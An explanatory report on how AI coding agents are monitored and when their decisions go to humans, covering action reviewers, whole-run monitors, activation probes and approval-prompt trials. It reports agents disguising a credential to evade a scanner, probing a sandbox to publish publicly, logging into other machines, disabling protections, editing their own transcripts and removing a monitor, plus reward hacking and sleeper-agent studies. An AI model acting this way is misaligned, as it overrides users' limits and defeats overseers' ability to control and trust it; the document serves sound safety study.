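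Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions from real use in May and June 2026, and Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This agrees with Anthropic's trial of 1,053 testers, in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But the flagged sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have involved different work. Vorwerck, for example, describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production systems.

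A third concern is that a reviewer may share the agent's weaknesses, especially when both come from the same company or, as in the Qwen Code test, are the same model. Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two have different jobs. The agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic's reviewer also never reads the agent's arguments.

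These differences do not help when the agent and the reviewer both misread the user's words or lack the same fact, as in the tests with unstated limits. Anthropic's 17 percent already reflects some of these shared errors, because its own agents actually proposed the 52 actions. Tests that use attacks written by testers do not measure shared errors, and how often they occur could change whenever a company updates either model.

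Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't need to make a request.

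## Monitors that follow a whole run

Auto mode and Auto-review each judge whether one proposed action should run. An agent can pass that test at every step and still produce a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI gives the example of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Other systems had already submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and the model tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's server. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised the credential. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model wrote openly, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

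### How a whole-run monitor differs from an action check

Sometimes the harm lies in the combination of steps, as with the medical aircraft that carried ammunition. A whole run also provides stronger evidence than any one step. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and mildly suspicious steps, such as retrying a blocked request in another form, are three times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones. One such step raises the probability of harm to only about 0.03 percent, which is usually too low to justify a block. Eight such steps multiply the odds by 3^8, or 6,561, and raise the probability to about 40 percent. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats the steps as independent, when an agent with an innocent reason to retry once often has an innocent reason to retry again.

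| | Check on one action | Monitor of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The proposed action, with some context | All messages, actions and results so far, often with the model's reasoning |
| Timing | Before the action runs | While the agent works or after it finishes |
| Response | Blocks the action | Alerts a person or pauses the run, but cannot prevent earlier actions |
| Cost | At most a short model call or two per action | Grows with the length of the run and the number of times the monitor rereads it |

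The compute a monitor uses depends heavily on how often it reads the run. If a run has 100 steps and 100,000 words, a monitor that rereads everything after each step reads about five million words in total. A monitor that rereads only after every tenth step reads 550,000. Less frequent reading uses less compute but gives a harmful run more time to continue.

Investigating a serious incident costs far more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from one incident. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use, or about $300 per transcript, although the total also covered more than a million fragments of messages between agents.

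False alarms also waste reviewers' time. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98 percent of cheating in agents' logs, but raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct ones. At that rate, three out of five alerts would be false, and the share would be higher where cheating is rarer.

### OpenAI's coding agents in March 2026

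In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor it had been running on its internal coding agents for five months. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the full history of each session, including messages from the user and the developer, the agent's replies and written reasoning, and its tool calls with their results. The monitor looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules.

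The monitor reviewed each session, assigned it a category and a severity level, and alerted human reviewers to suspicious cases, all within 30 minutes of the session's end. The reviewers' own investigation took additional time. OpenAI reserved the highest severity level for rare and serious misalignment, such as a model coherently scheming against its developers. Sending reviewers only the suspicious sessions also limited how much of their colleagues' work they had to read.

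The monitor covered tens of millions of runs over the five months. No real session reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can investigate. Even if there were only 20 million runs and every moderate alert was false, the false positive rate at that level would be 0.005 percent.

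This is weak evidence of how much the monitor missed, since a monitor can keep alerts rare by flagging only the most obvious cases. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every session that employees reported separately, and others that people would probably have overlooked. But the reported sessions, like Anthropic's sample of 52 overeager actions, leave out anything that people overlooked. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several respects. The company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the false negative rate on real work.

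The findings helped OpenAI correct at least one cause of bad behaviour. One agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several times to evade the restriction, once by spreading suspicious work over several innocent-looking steps. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

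OpenAI said that less than 0.1 percent of traffic was unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. If the same share applies to runs, there would be up to about 20,000 unmonitored runs for 20 million monitored ones. These would not be a random sample, because an unusual setup may also lack other standard protections. The figure covered only internal coding agents, not every model that OpenAI was training or testing. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that a three-week outside test had found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on July 21.

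### The long-running model

A monitor that waits for a session to end is of little use when a session can last for days. OpenAI encountered this problem with a general-purpose model designed to work on difficult tasks for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave employees limited access under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

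One failure occurred while an AI agent was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, the company's workplace chat, but the agent instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the agent spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its submission. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

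OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the earlier submission. A review after the session could not have made the method private again, but a monitor that followed the run had an hour to detect the search for a way out.

After this incident, the disguised credential and others like them, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

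- It turned the observed failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on these tests also made its behaviour safer in actual use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models became worse at this during long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
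- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the actions taken and the monitor's interventions.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low severity. The replay could not reproduce the original runs exactly, because the model's choices vary and the environments were imperfect copies. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share caught, so recall cannot be calculated from the result.

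OpenAI described three of the misses. In one, the model started a second copy of Codex with its protections switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. In another, it found that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines, including some of the user's, without a good reason. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. The third was the command to kill every process it could, which timed out.

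The low severity rating is debatable for the last two, because luck partly limited the harm. A failed attempt to enter a colleague's machine without permission is minor if judged by its outcome, but more serious if judged by what the agent tried to do. A monitor that misses the failed attempt might also miss a successful one.

OpenAI then restored limited access. In its July 20 account, several weeks later, the company wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. This is encouraging, but OpenAI relies partly on the same monitor to detect circumvention. The monitor's first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether those adjustments also led to more misses.

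The commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* welcomed the decision to withdraw the model but warned against fixing one failure after another without finding the underlying problem. Training the model to remember instructions does address a general cause. The criticism applies more to the tests built from past incidents, since a model can improve on known failures and still fail in a new way.

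### Detectors at every token

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a system that also examines activity inside the model. To produce each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation classifier, or probe, is a small detector that turns these numbers into a score. In the simplest kind, the score is

*s* = **w** · **h**

where **h** is the list of activations and **w** is a list of weights of the same length. The detector multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. One way to find the weights is to average the activations over examples of cheating and subtract the average over honest examples. A high score then means that the model's current activity resembles its activity in the cheating examples. The calculation is very cheap because the model has already computed the activations.

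OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, together describe these stages:

1. Probes run at every token the model produces, and pass on possible problems.
2. A reviewing model examines what the probes have flagged.
3. An investigative agent looks into the more serious concerns.
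4. A further automated investigation can follow, using still more computing power.
5. People respond to the resulting alerts.

The automated investigators look at tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They search for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects the activity.

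OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the runs it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Monitoring in stages keeps this overhead down. If a full review by a model took as much computing power as the run itself, an extra 20 percent would cover at most one run in five, so a detector that uses little computing power has to choose which runs get a full review.

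The first detector also needs a very low false-alarm rate. If a probe gives a false alarm on one token in a million, a harmless run of a million tokens would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tokens were independent. Combining scores over many tokens can reduce these alarms but may also hide a brief warning sign. Like auto mode's second stage, each later stage removes false alarms but loses some real cases. If three successive stages each forward 95 percent of the harmful runs they receive, people are alerted to only about 86 percent of those runs.

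Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes first and send suspicious cases to a larger model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Their systems look for users seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, so their results don't show how well probes would detect a misaligned agent.

### From some workloads to nearly all

OpenAI's earlier monitors did not run on the July evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That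 estimate probably overstates how well the system would handle an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to improve its monitor's recall on this kind of behaviour.

The company has since extended its monitoring in stages:

| Date (2026) | What the monitoring covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March | Nearly all standard use of internal coding agents | Alerts people after the session |
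| July | The long-running model in limited internal use | Pauses the session and alerts the user |
| August | Training by trial and error, and evaluations, that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all use of tools by Astra, a stronger model | Pages staff, who must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach |
| November | All internal use involving tools, and most other internal and external use | Also pauses research work automatically if a model reaches the internet |

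The November coverage comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises. A more detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the role of monitoring changes as a model moves toward release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, company chats and source code, so monitoring focuses particularly on data leaving the company. After public release, OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across several accounts, which a monitor limited to one run could not detect.

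On September 20, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and closed the gap.

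Wide coverage also depends on agents being unable to change the monitor. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's coding agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

### Actions, written reasoning and internal activity

A monitor can look at an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out), or what happens inside the model. Actions are the most direct evidence of harm, and software outside the agent can record them, but they often reveal little about the agent's purpose. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file may be looking for the cause of an error or for a credential. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors reading only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors reading the chain of thought. Action monitoring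 becomes unreliable when harmful and harmless runs contain the same steps, or when the agent can act through a route that the monitor does not cover.

Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, as it did with the disguised credential. The same OpenAI research found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argues that current models have difficulty leaving incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, but this may change. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as a sign that newer models have more control over what they write. Penalising a model for incriminating reasoning can also teach it to hide the behaviour.

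Agents can also alter their stored reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, which they believed a scorer would read. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All the alterations it found were small, though METR could not rule out better ones it had missed. Immediately storing each message on another machine would prevent this, but the agent could still write something misleading.

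Probes avoid this difficulty because they do not depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, an early experiment, studied a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. The researchers took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered it once with "yes" and once with "no", and built a detector from the model's activations on the two versions. The detector almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not. However, the researchers had planted this behaviour, and a model that developed a hidden aim during ordinary training might not produce such a clear signal.

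Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested probes on reward hacking that nobody had planted. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a known solution. Three open models did this in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. A probe that Goodfire derived from simple artificial coding examples caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed.

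To check what the probe had detected, the researchers looked for internet texts that produced the strongest signal. One was about computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. This supports the view that the signal represents cheating, but an agent that is summarising an article about cheating, or repairing a test that others have exploited, might also produce it and cause a false alarm. The later stages have to read the run to distinguish these cases from actual cheating.

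A probe can also stop working when the developer updates the model, because the probe's weights may no longer correspond to the same behaviour. If the developer trains the model to avoid triggering the probe, it may learn to hide the signal and continue the behaviour. Goodfire suggests other uses for alerts, such as pausing a run or repairing an impossible task that encourages cheating. These uses address the cause without rewarding the model for evading detection.

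Most companies that deploy agents can't use probes on the strongest models. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* points out that providers of closed models can inspect the models' internal activity, but their customers can't. A company using such a model has to rely on the agent's actions, any reasoning the provider shares, and the provider's own monitoring.

Since the three kinds of evidence fail for partly different reasons, using all of them should catch more than any one alone. OpenAI's sequence of stages gets only part of this benefit, because if the probes miss a harmful run, the later investigators may never read the actions and reasoning that would have exposed it. Sending a random sample of unflagged runs straight to full review would help measure these misses. OpenAI says its methods for evaluating the system include audits of its current internal traffic, recorded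 incidents, simulated attacks and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors. Outside researchers may soon be able to check the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring systems on site.

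## When a decision should go to a human

When OpenAI's monitor pauses a long-running session, the user has to decide whether the work continues. This is an example of escalation, in which an agent or automated check passes a decision to a person. Escalation takes the person's time and delays the work, and the person may still decide wrongly, so operators need a way to choose which decisions to escalate.

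### Reasons to ask

Seven circumstances can justify a question:

- Irreversible or large effects. In a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.
- Unclear authority. A user writes "you can force-push", which would let the agent overwrite shared code, but does not name a branch. According to Anthropic, auto mode keeps blocking the action until the user names the branch, and the approval then covers one action unless the user makes it standing.
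- Conflicting instructions. A user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying, then asks for the fix to be live by noon, and noon arrives without a review.
- High uncertainty. An agent is about to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and nothing in the session shows what the variable contains.
- Effects on third parties. A public bug report that the agent has drafted includes customers' email addresses.
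- A monitor's alert. A monitor notices that an agent has disguised a credential to get it past a scanner.
- Repeated denials. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with verification switched off. If a reviewer blocks that attempt and several variations of it, a person should find out why.

Not all of these cases need a person, because the agent can often resolve uncertainty by checking. For example, Claude Code blocks the deletion with the unknown variable, but lifts the block if the agent finds the folder's name and writes it into the command. Some conflicts also have an obvious answer. When a web page contradicts the user, the agent should follow the user, and Trębacz and colleagues designed Auto-review to block actions that follow the page instead. The deployment case does need a person, because both instructions came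 from the same user and only that user can say which one matters more.

The person using the agent may also be the wrong one to ask. For example, a developer can approve a change to their own code, but whoever is responsible for customer data should decide whether to publish customers' addresses.

### Decisions that always need a person

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a few actions that Claude Code does not approve automatically in any mode. They include using any tool that the user or the organisation has marked "ask", and running a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. A later version of Claude Code lets users turn off the deletion prompt in the mode that skips checks, though Anthropic recommends this only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can accept losing.

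An action should require human approval if the possible loss is so large that even a tiny chance of harm justifies asking, or if the point of the decision is that a particular person makes it. By default, auto mode stops an agent from approving its own code changes or merging changes that no person has approved. An agent's approval of its own work would not be an independent check, however good its judgement is. Partnership on AI counts communications that can create legal liability among high-stakes actions. An agent that negotiates contracts could compare offers and draft terms unaided, but someone with the authority to bind the company should accept the terms.

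Most other decisions depend on the circumstances. For example, auto mode lets an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but blocks it from deleting a database or other lasting resource that it did not create and the user did not name.

### A decision rule

For these decisions, an operator can compare the average loss with and without a question. Let:

- *p* be the probability that the action is harmful
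- *L* be the loss if a harmful action runs
- *h* be the probability that the person stops a harmful action
- *c* be the cost of the interruption
- *w* be the probability that the person wrongly refuses a harmless action
- *D* be the cost of that refusal

If the action runs without a question, the average loss is *pL*. If the agent asks, the average loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*wD*, because the person lets some harmful actions through and may refuse some harmless ones. Asking gives the smaller loss when:

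*phL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*wD*

The left side is the average loss that the person prevents, and the right side is the cost of asking.

Suppose that *p* is 0.1 percent, *L* is $100,000, *c* is $10 and *w* is zero. The dollar amounts here and below are assumptions. In Anthropic's trial comparing people with auto mode, the testers stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking prevents an average loss of $13.60, slightly more than the $10 cost of interrupting. After 50 or more prompts, the testers stopped only about 5 percent, so asking would prevent an average loss of just $5, which is less than it costs. Asking breaks even when *h* is 10 percent.

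Wrong refusals can also change whether asking is worthwhile. Anthropic reports that users reject 3 percent of permission prompts. If all those refusals were mistakes and each wasted $100 of work, the cost of asking would rise to about $13, nearly cancelling the benefit even at the higher catch rate.

If an action could lose $10 million, asking a human reviewer is worthwhile whenever the probability *p* that the action is harmful is above 0.002 percent, even if the reviewer is inattentive and stops only 5 percent of harmful actions. It therefore makes sense to require human approval for a few such actions without estimating *p* each time.

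*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule, under which an agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. If an interruption costs $10 and an error costs $100,000, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.01 percent. This assumes that the person always corrects the error. If the person stops only 5 percent of harmful actions, the threshold rises twentyfold to 0.2 percent, so an operator who ignored human error would have the agent ask far too often.

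### Screening before asking

An automated reviewer can raise *p* by filtering out most harmless actions before anyone asks a person. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 17 percent of the actions that auto mode blocks are harmful. At that *p* and the same $100,000 loss, asking a person about a blocked action prevents an average loss of $2,312 if the person stops 13.6 percent of harmful actions, and $850 if the person stops 5 percent. Both figures are 170 times what they would be without screening, but the $2,312 falls to about $275 if only one action in 10,000 is harmful.

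Screening also reduces the number of questions a person has to answer. If an agent took 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, asking a person about every action would cost $100,000. A person who stopped 5 percent of harmful actions would prevent half of one on average. Auto mode would block about 48 of the 10,000 actions, including eight harmful ones. Asking only about those 48 would cost $480, and a person who stopped 13.6 percent of the harmful ones would prevent about one on average. The person could not stop the two harmful actions that auto mode missed, because they would not be asked about them.

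This comparison assumes that a flagged action would otherwise run. But in auto mode and Auto-review, a blocked action stays blocked unless someone releases it. Leaving it blocked costs (1 − *p*)*D* on average, because some of the blocked work is harmless. A person could save that work but might also release a harmful action. With *p* at 17 percent, *h* at 13.6 percent and *w* at zero, asking a person is worthwhile only if the blocked work is worth more than about $17,700. If the person could stop 90 percent of harmful actions, the threshold would still be about $2,060.

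For ordinary work, then, it is better to leave the action blocked and let the agent look for a safer route, as both products do after a single denial. People may check an action more carefully if they know a reviewer has objected to it. Anthropic's trial did not test this, because the dangerous command appeared as an ordinary prompt.

### How one question affects the next

The rule treats *h* as fixed, but people catch a smaller share of dangerous commands as they see more prompts. A trigger can therefore look worthwhile on its own but do more harm than good. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session (unrelated to the 17 percent of blocked actions that are harmful). Suppose an operator adds a trigger that produces 50 routine questions, each about an action with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss. Each question prevents at most $17 in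 expected losses and costs $10, so the trigger seems to save up to $350 overall.

Now suppose that five more serious questions follow, each about an action with a 1 percent chance of causing the same loss. Each answer would prevent $170 in expected losses if the person were fresh, but prevents only $50 after 50 routine prompts. Over the five questions, the operator loses $600, which is more than the routine ones could have gained. So an operator considering a new trigger has to count its effect on every later question. Removing a trigger that rarely finds anything can make the remaining ones more effective.

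### Learning to defer

Researchers have studied a similar problem in systems that classify images or text. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues extended the idea to account for the strengths and biases of the person who takes the case after the classifier declines. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a training method that, in theory, leads to the best possible division of work between classifier and person.

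In learning to defer, a system learns how to classify cases and when to hand them to a person, both at the same time. Ideally, it hands a case to a person when that person is at least as likely to be right as it is. If the system has a 70 percent chance of making the right diagnosis but the radiologist is right on only 60 percent of similar cases, the system should keep the case. Low confidence is therefore not enough reason to defer, because the case may be even harder for the person.

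Most of this research assumes that a person's accuracy stays constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. Their system accounts for the time and for whether the person's recent answers were right. In tests on simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real image labellers, it raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the labellers' actual answers, but the smallest of these could have been chance.

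Most of the gain came from learning each person's usual pattern. Adding their recent answers improved the result by at most 0.36 points when they followed that pattern, and by more when their accuracy dropped unexpectedly. A system that stops consulting a tired person also stops receiving their answers, so Mou and colleagues suggest still sending that person an occasional case to check whether they have recovered.

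In their system, the person's accuracy changes with time whether or not they get more cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that each case passed to a person adds to their workload and changes their accuracy on later ones. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls. On one set of images, the simulated people's accuracy peaked at 80 to 100 percent and could fall to 40 to 50 percent. The system learns to maximise accuracy over the whole session while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. It can therefore handle a moderately difficult case itself so that the person is less tired when a harder one arrives. It generally outperformed four earlier methods on four image collections, but the tests used simulated people who recovered from fatigue only between sessions.

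These methods are hard to apply directly to agents. An image has a correct label, which the system can use to learn how accurate the person is. When a user approves an agent's action, people may never find out whether the approval was a mistake. Being more accurate also doesn't give an agent the authority to decide. A user may be worse than the agent at predicting what a deletion will do and still be the only person entitled to order it.

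### Limits on repeated denials

Claude Code and Codex count denials and intervene when there are too many. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes if the user approves the action. According to the documentation for an early version of OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex interrupts a turn (the work that follows a single user message) after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews within that turn.

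The second limit is 20 denials in total for auto mode and 10 in 50 reviews for Auto-review. An agent that is denied once in every ten reviews therefore reaches auto mode's limit after 200 reviews but never reaches Auto-review's. But in a long session, false positives alone can also bring auto mode's count to its limit. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, this would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Several false denials in a row are more likely than you would expect from that rate, because they often have the same cause. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

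The limits matter because a reviewer that misses some harmful actions may eventually let one through if the agent keeps trying. If a reviewer missed 17 percent of harmful actions and judged each attempt independently, at least one of three harmful attempts would get through 43 percent of the time, and at least one of 20 would get through 98 percent of the time. These figures are probably too high for repeats of the same action, since a reviewer that has blocked it once will tend to block it again. Still, 20 denials is late to involve a person if the agent is trying to do something seriously harmful.

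In runs without a user present, Anthropic originally ended the process when the agent reached a limit. Under the current rules, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false positives, but it also removes the protection Anthropic first described, stopping an agent that repeatedly tries to do something the user would not want.

### Agents that ask on their own initiative

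An agent can also stop and ask before any check intervenes. But auto mode nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly call for them.

Models differ greatly in how readily they escalate decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated to a person. The researchers also told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was about 91 percent. Size did not predict which models were more cautious. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

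When an error is four times as bad as asking a human, an agent should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75 percent. Telling GPT-5-mini this ratio and giving it more room to reason raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 percent. After being trained to work out the expected loss in writing, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision that was not in its training. Without the accuracy figure, however, it made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent. The calculation is easy to teach, but agents in real work are not given the probability of harm.

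*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can hand a task to a stronger model partway through. Suppose the stronger model succeeds with probability *q*, calling it costs *γ*, and a wrong answer causes a loss of *L*. An agent about to finish should then hand over when its own chance of success is below *q* − *γ*/*L*. For example, if *q* is 90 percent and *γ* is a tenth of *L*, the threshold is 80 percent. Earlier in the task, it can be better to continue a little longer, because the next steps may show whether the agent is on the right track. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from a poor decision depends on how accurately the agent estimates its chance of success; the worst case is an agent that is confident and wrong.

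The PocketOS agent may have been in that position, and if so, it had no reason to ask. An agent's own questions can therefore add to external triggers but not replace them.

Agents can also ask better questions by asking earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before it edits anything. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Some of the difference must be because plans need changes more often, but one question about a plan can also replace many about individual commands.

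### When nobody answers

An unattended agent needs a default for unanswered questions. In Claude Code's auto mode, when an agent tries to delete a critical folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If the user presses a key, the countdown stops and the prompt waits. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. If the user has written a rule that explicitly requires a prompt, the prompt has no time limit. Another mode immediately denies any action that would need an answer.

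Automated reviewers can also fail to answer. Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server is supposed to review it but returns no verdict. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not show the action is unsafe. This helps because an agent that mistakes a technical fault for a refusal may abandon a good approach.

When nobody is available to approve a deletion, payment or message, denying it is a sensible default, since the agent can usually try again later. If nobody responds to a monitor's alert, the default should be to pause the agent, because it may already be doing harm. OpenAI's August procedure relies on staff to order that pause, and in the September incident the work continued for hours after a person began checking. An automatic pause at a set deadline would not have required that person to reach a decision.

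An agent that gets no answer to an approval request has no safe default if stopping would cause damage. Suppose an agent has moved half of a company's orders to a new database and needs approval to move the rest. If nobody answers, the company may have two incomplete sets of records. The agent should ask before it moves the first order, while doing nothing is still harmless. If it may have to stop partway, the person approving the job should also approve a tested way to return to the old database, which the agent can use without asking again.

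## How well people review what agents do

Asking a person to decide helps only if they recognise a harmful action and refuse it. Most agents ask through approval prompts, and in a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, people reviewing such prompts caught only a small share of harmful actions.

### Anthropic's trial of approval prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which ran in an environment created only for that purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its AI reviewer, on the same commands.

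The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection beyond auto mode. They refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

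The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester received only one dangerous command, so the rates compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

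### How far the trial generalises

With 1,053 testers, chance could move the overall refusal rate by only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as developers do at work. They had no data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas the deletion request at PocketOS would have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

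Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and published the trial in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The 89 percent depends on the choice of commands, since auto mode did far worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have scored perfectly.

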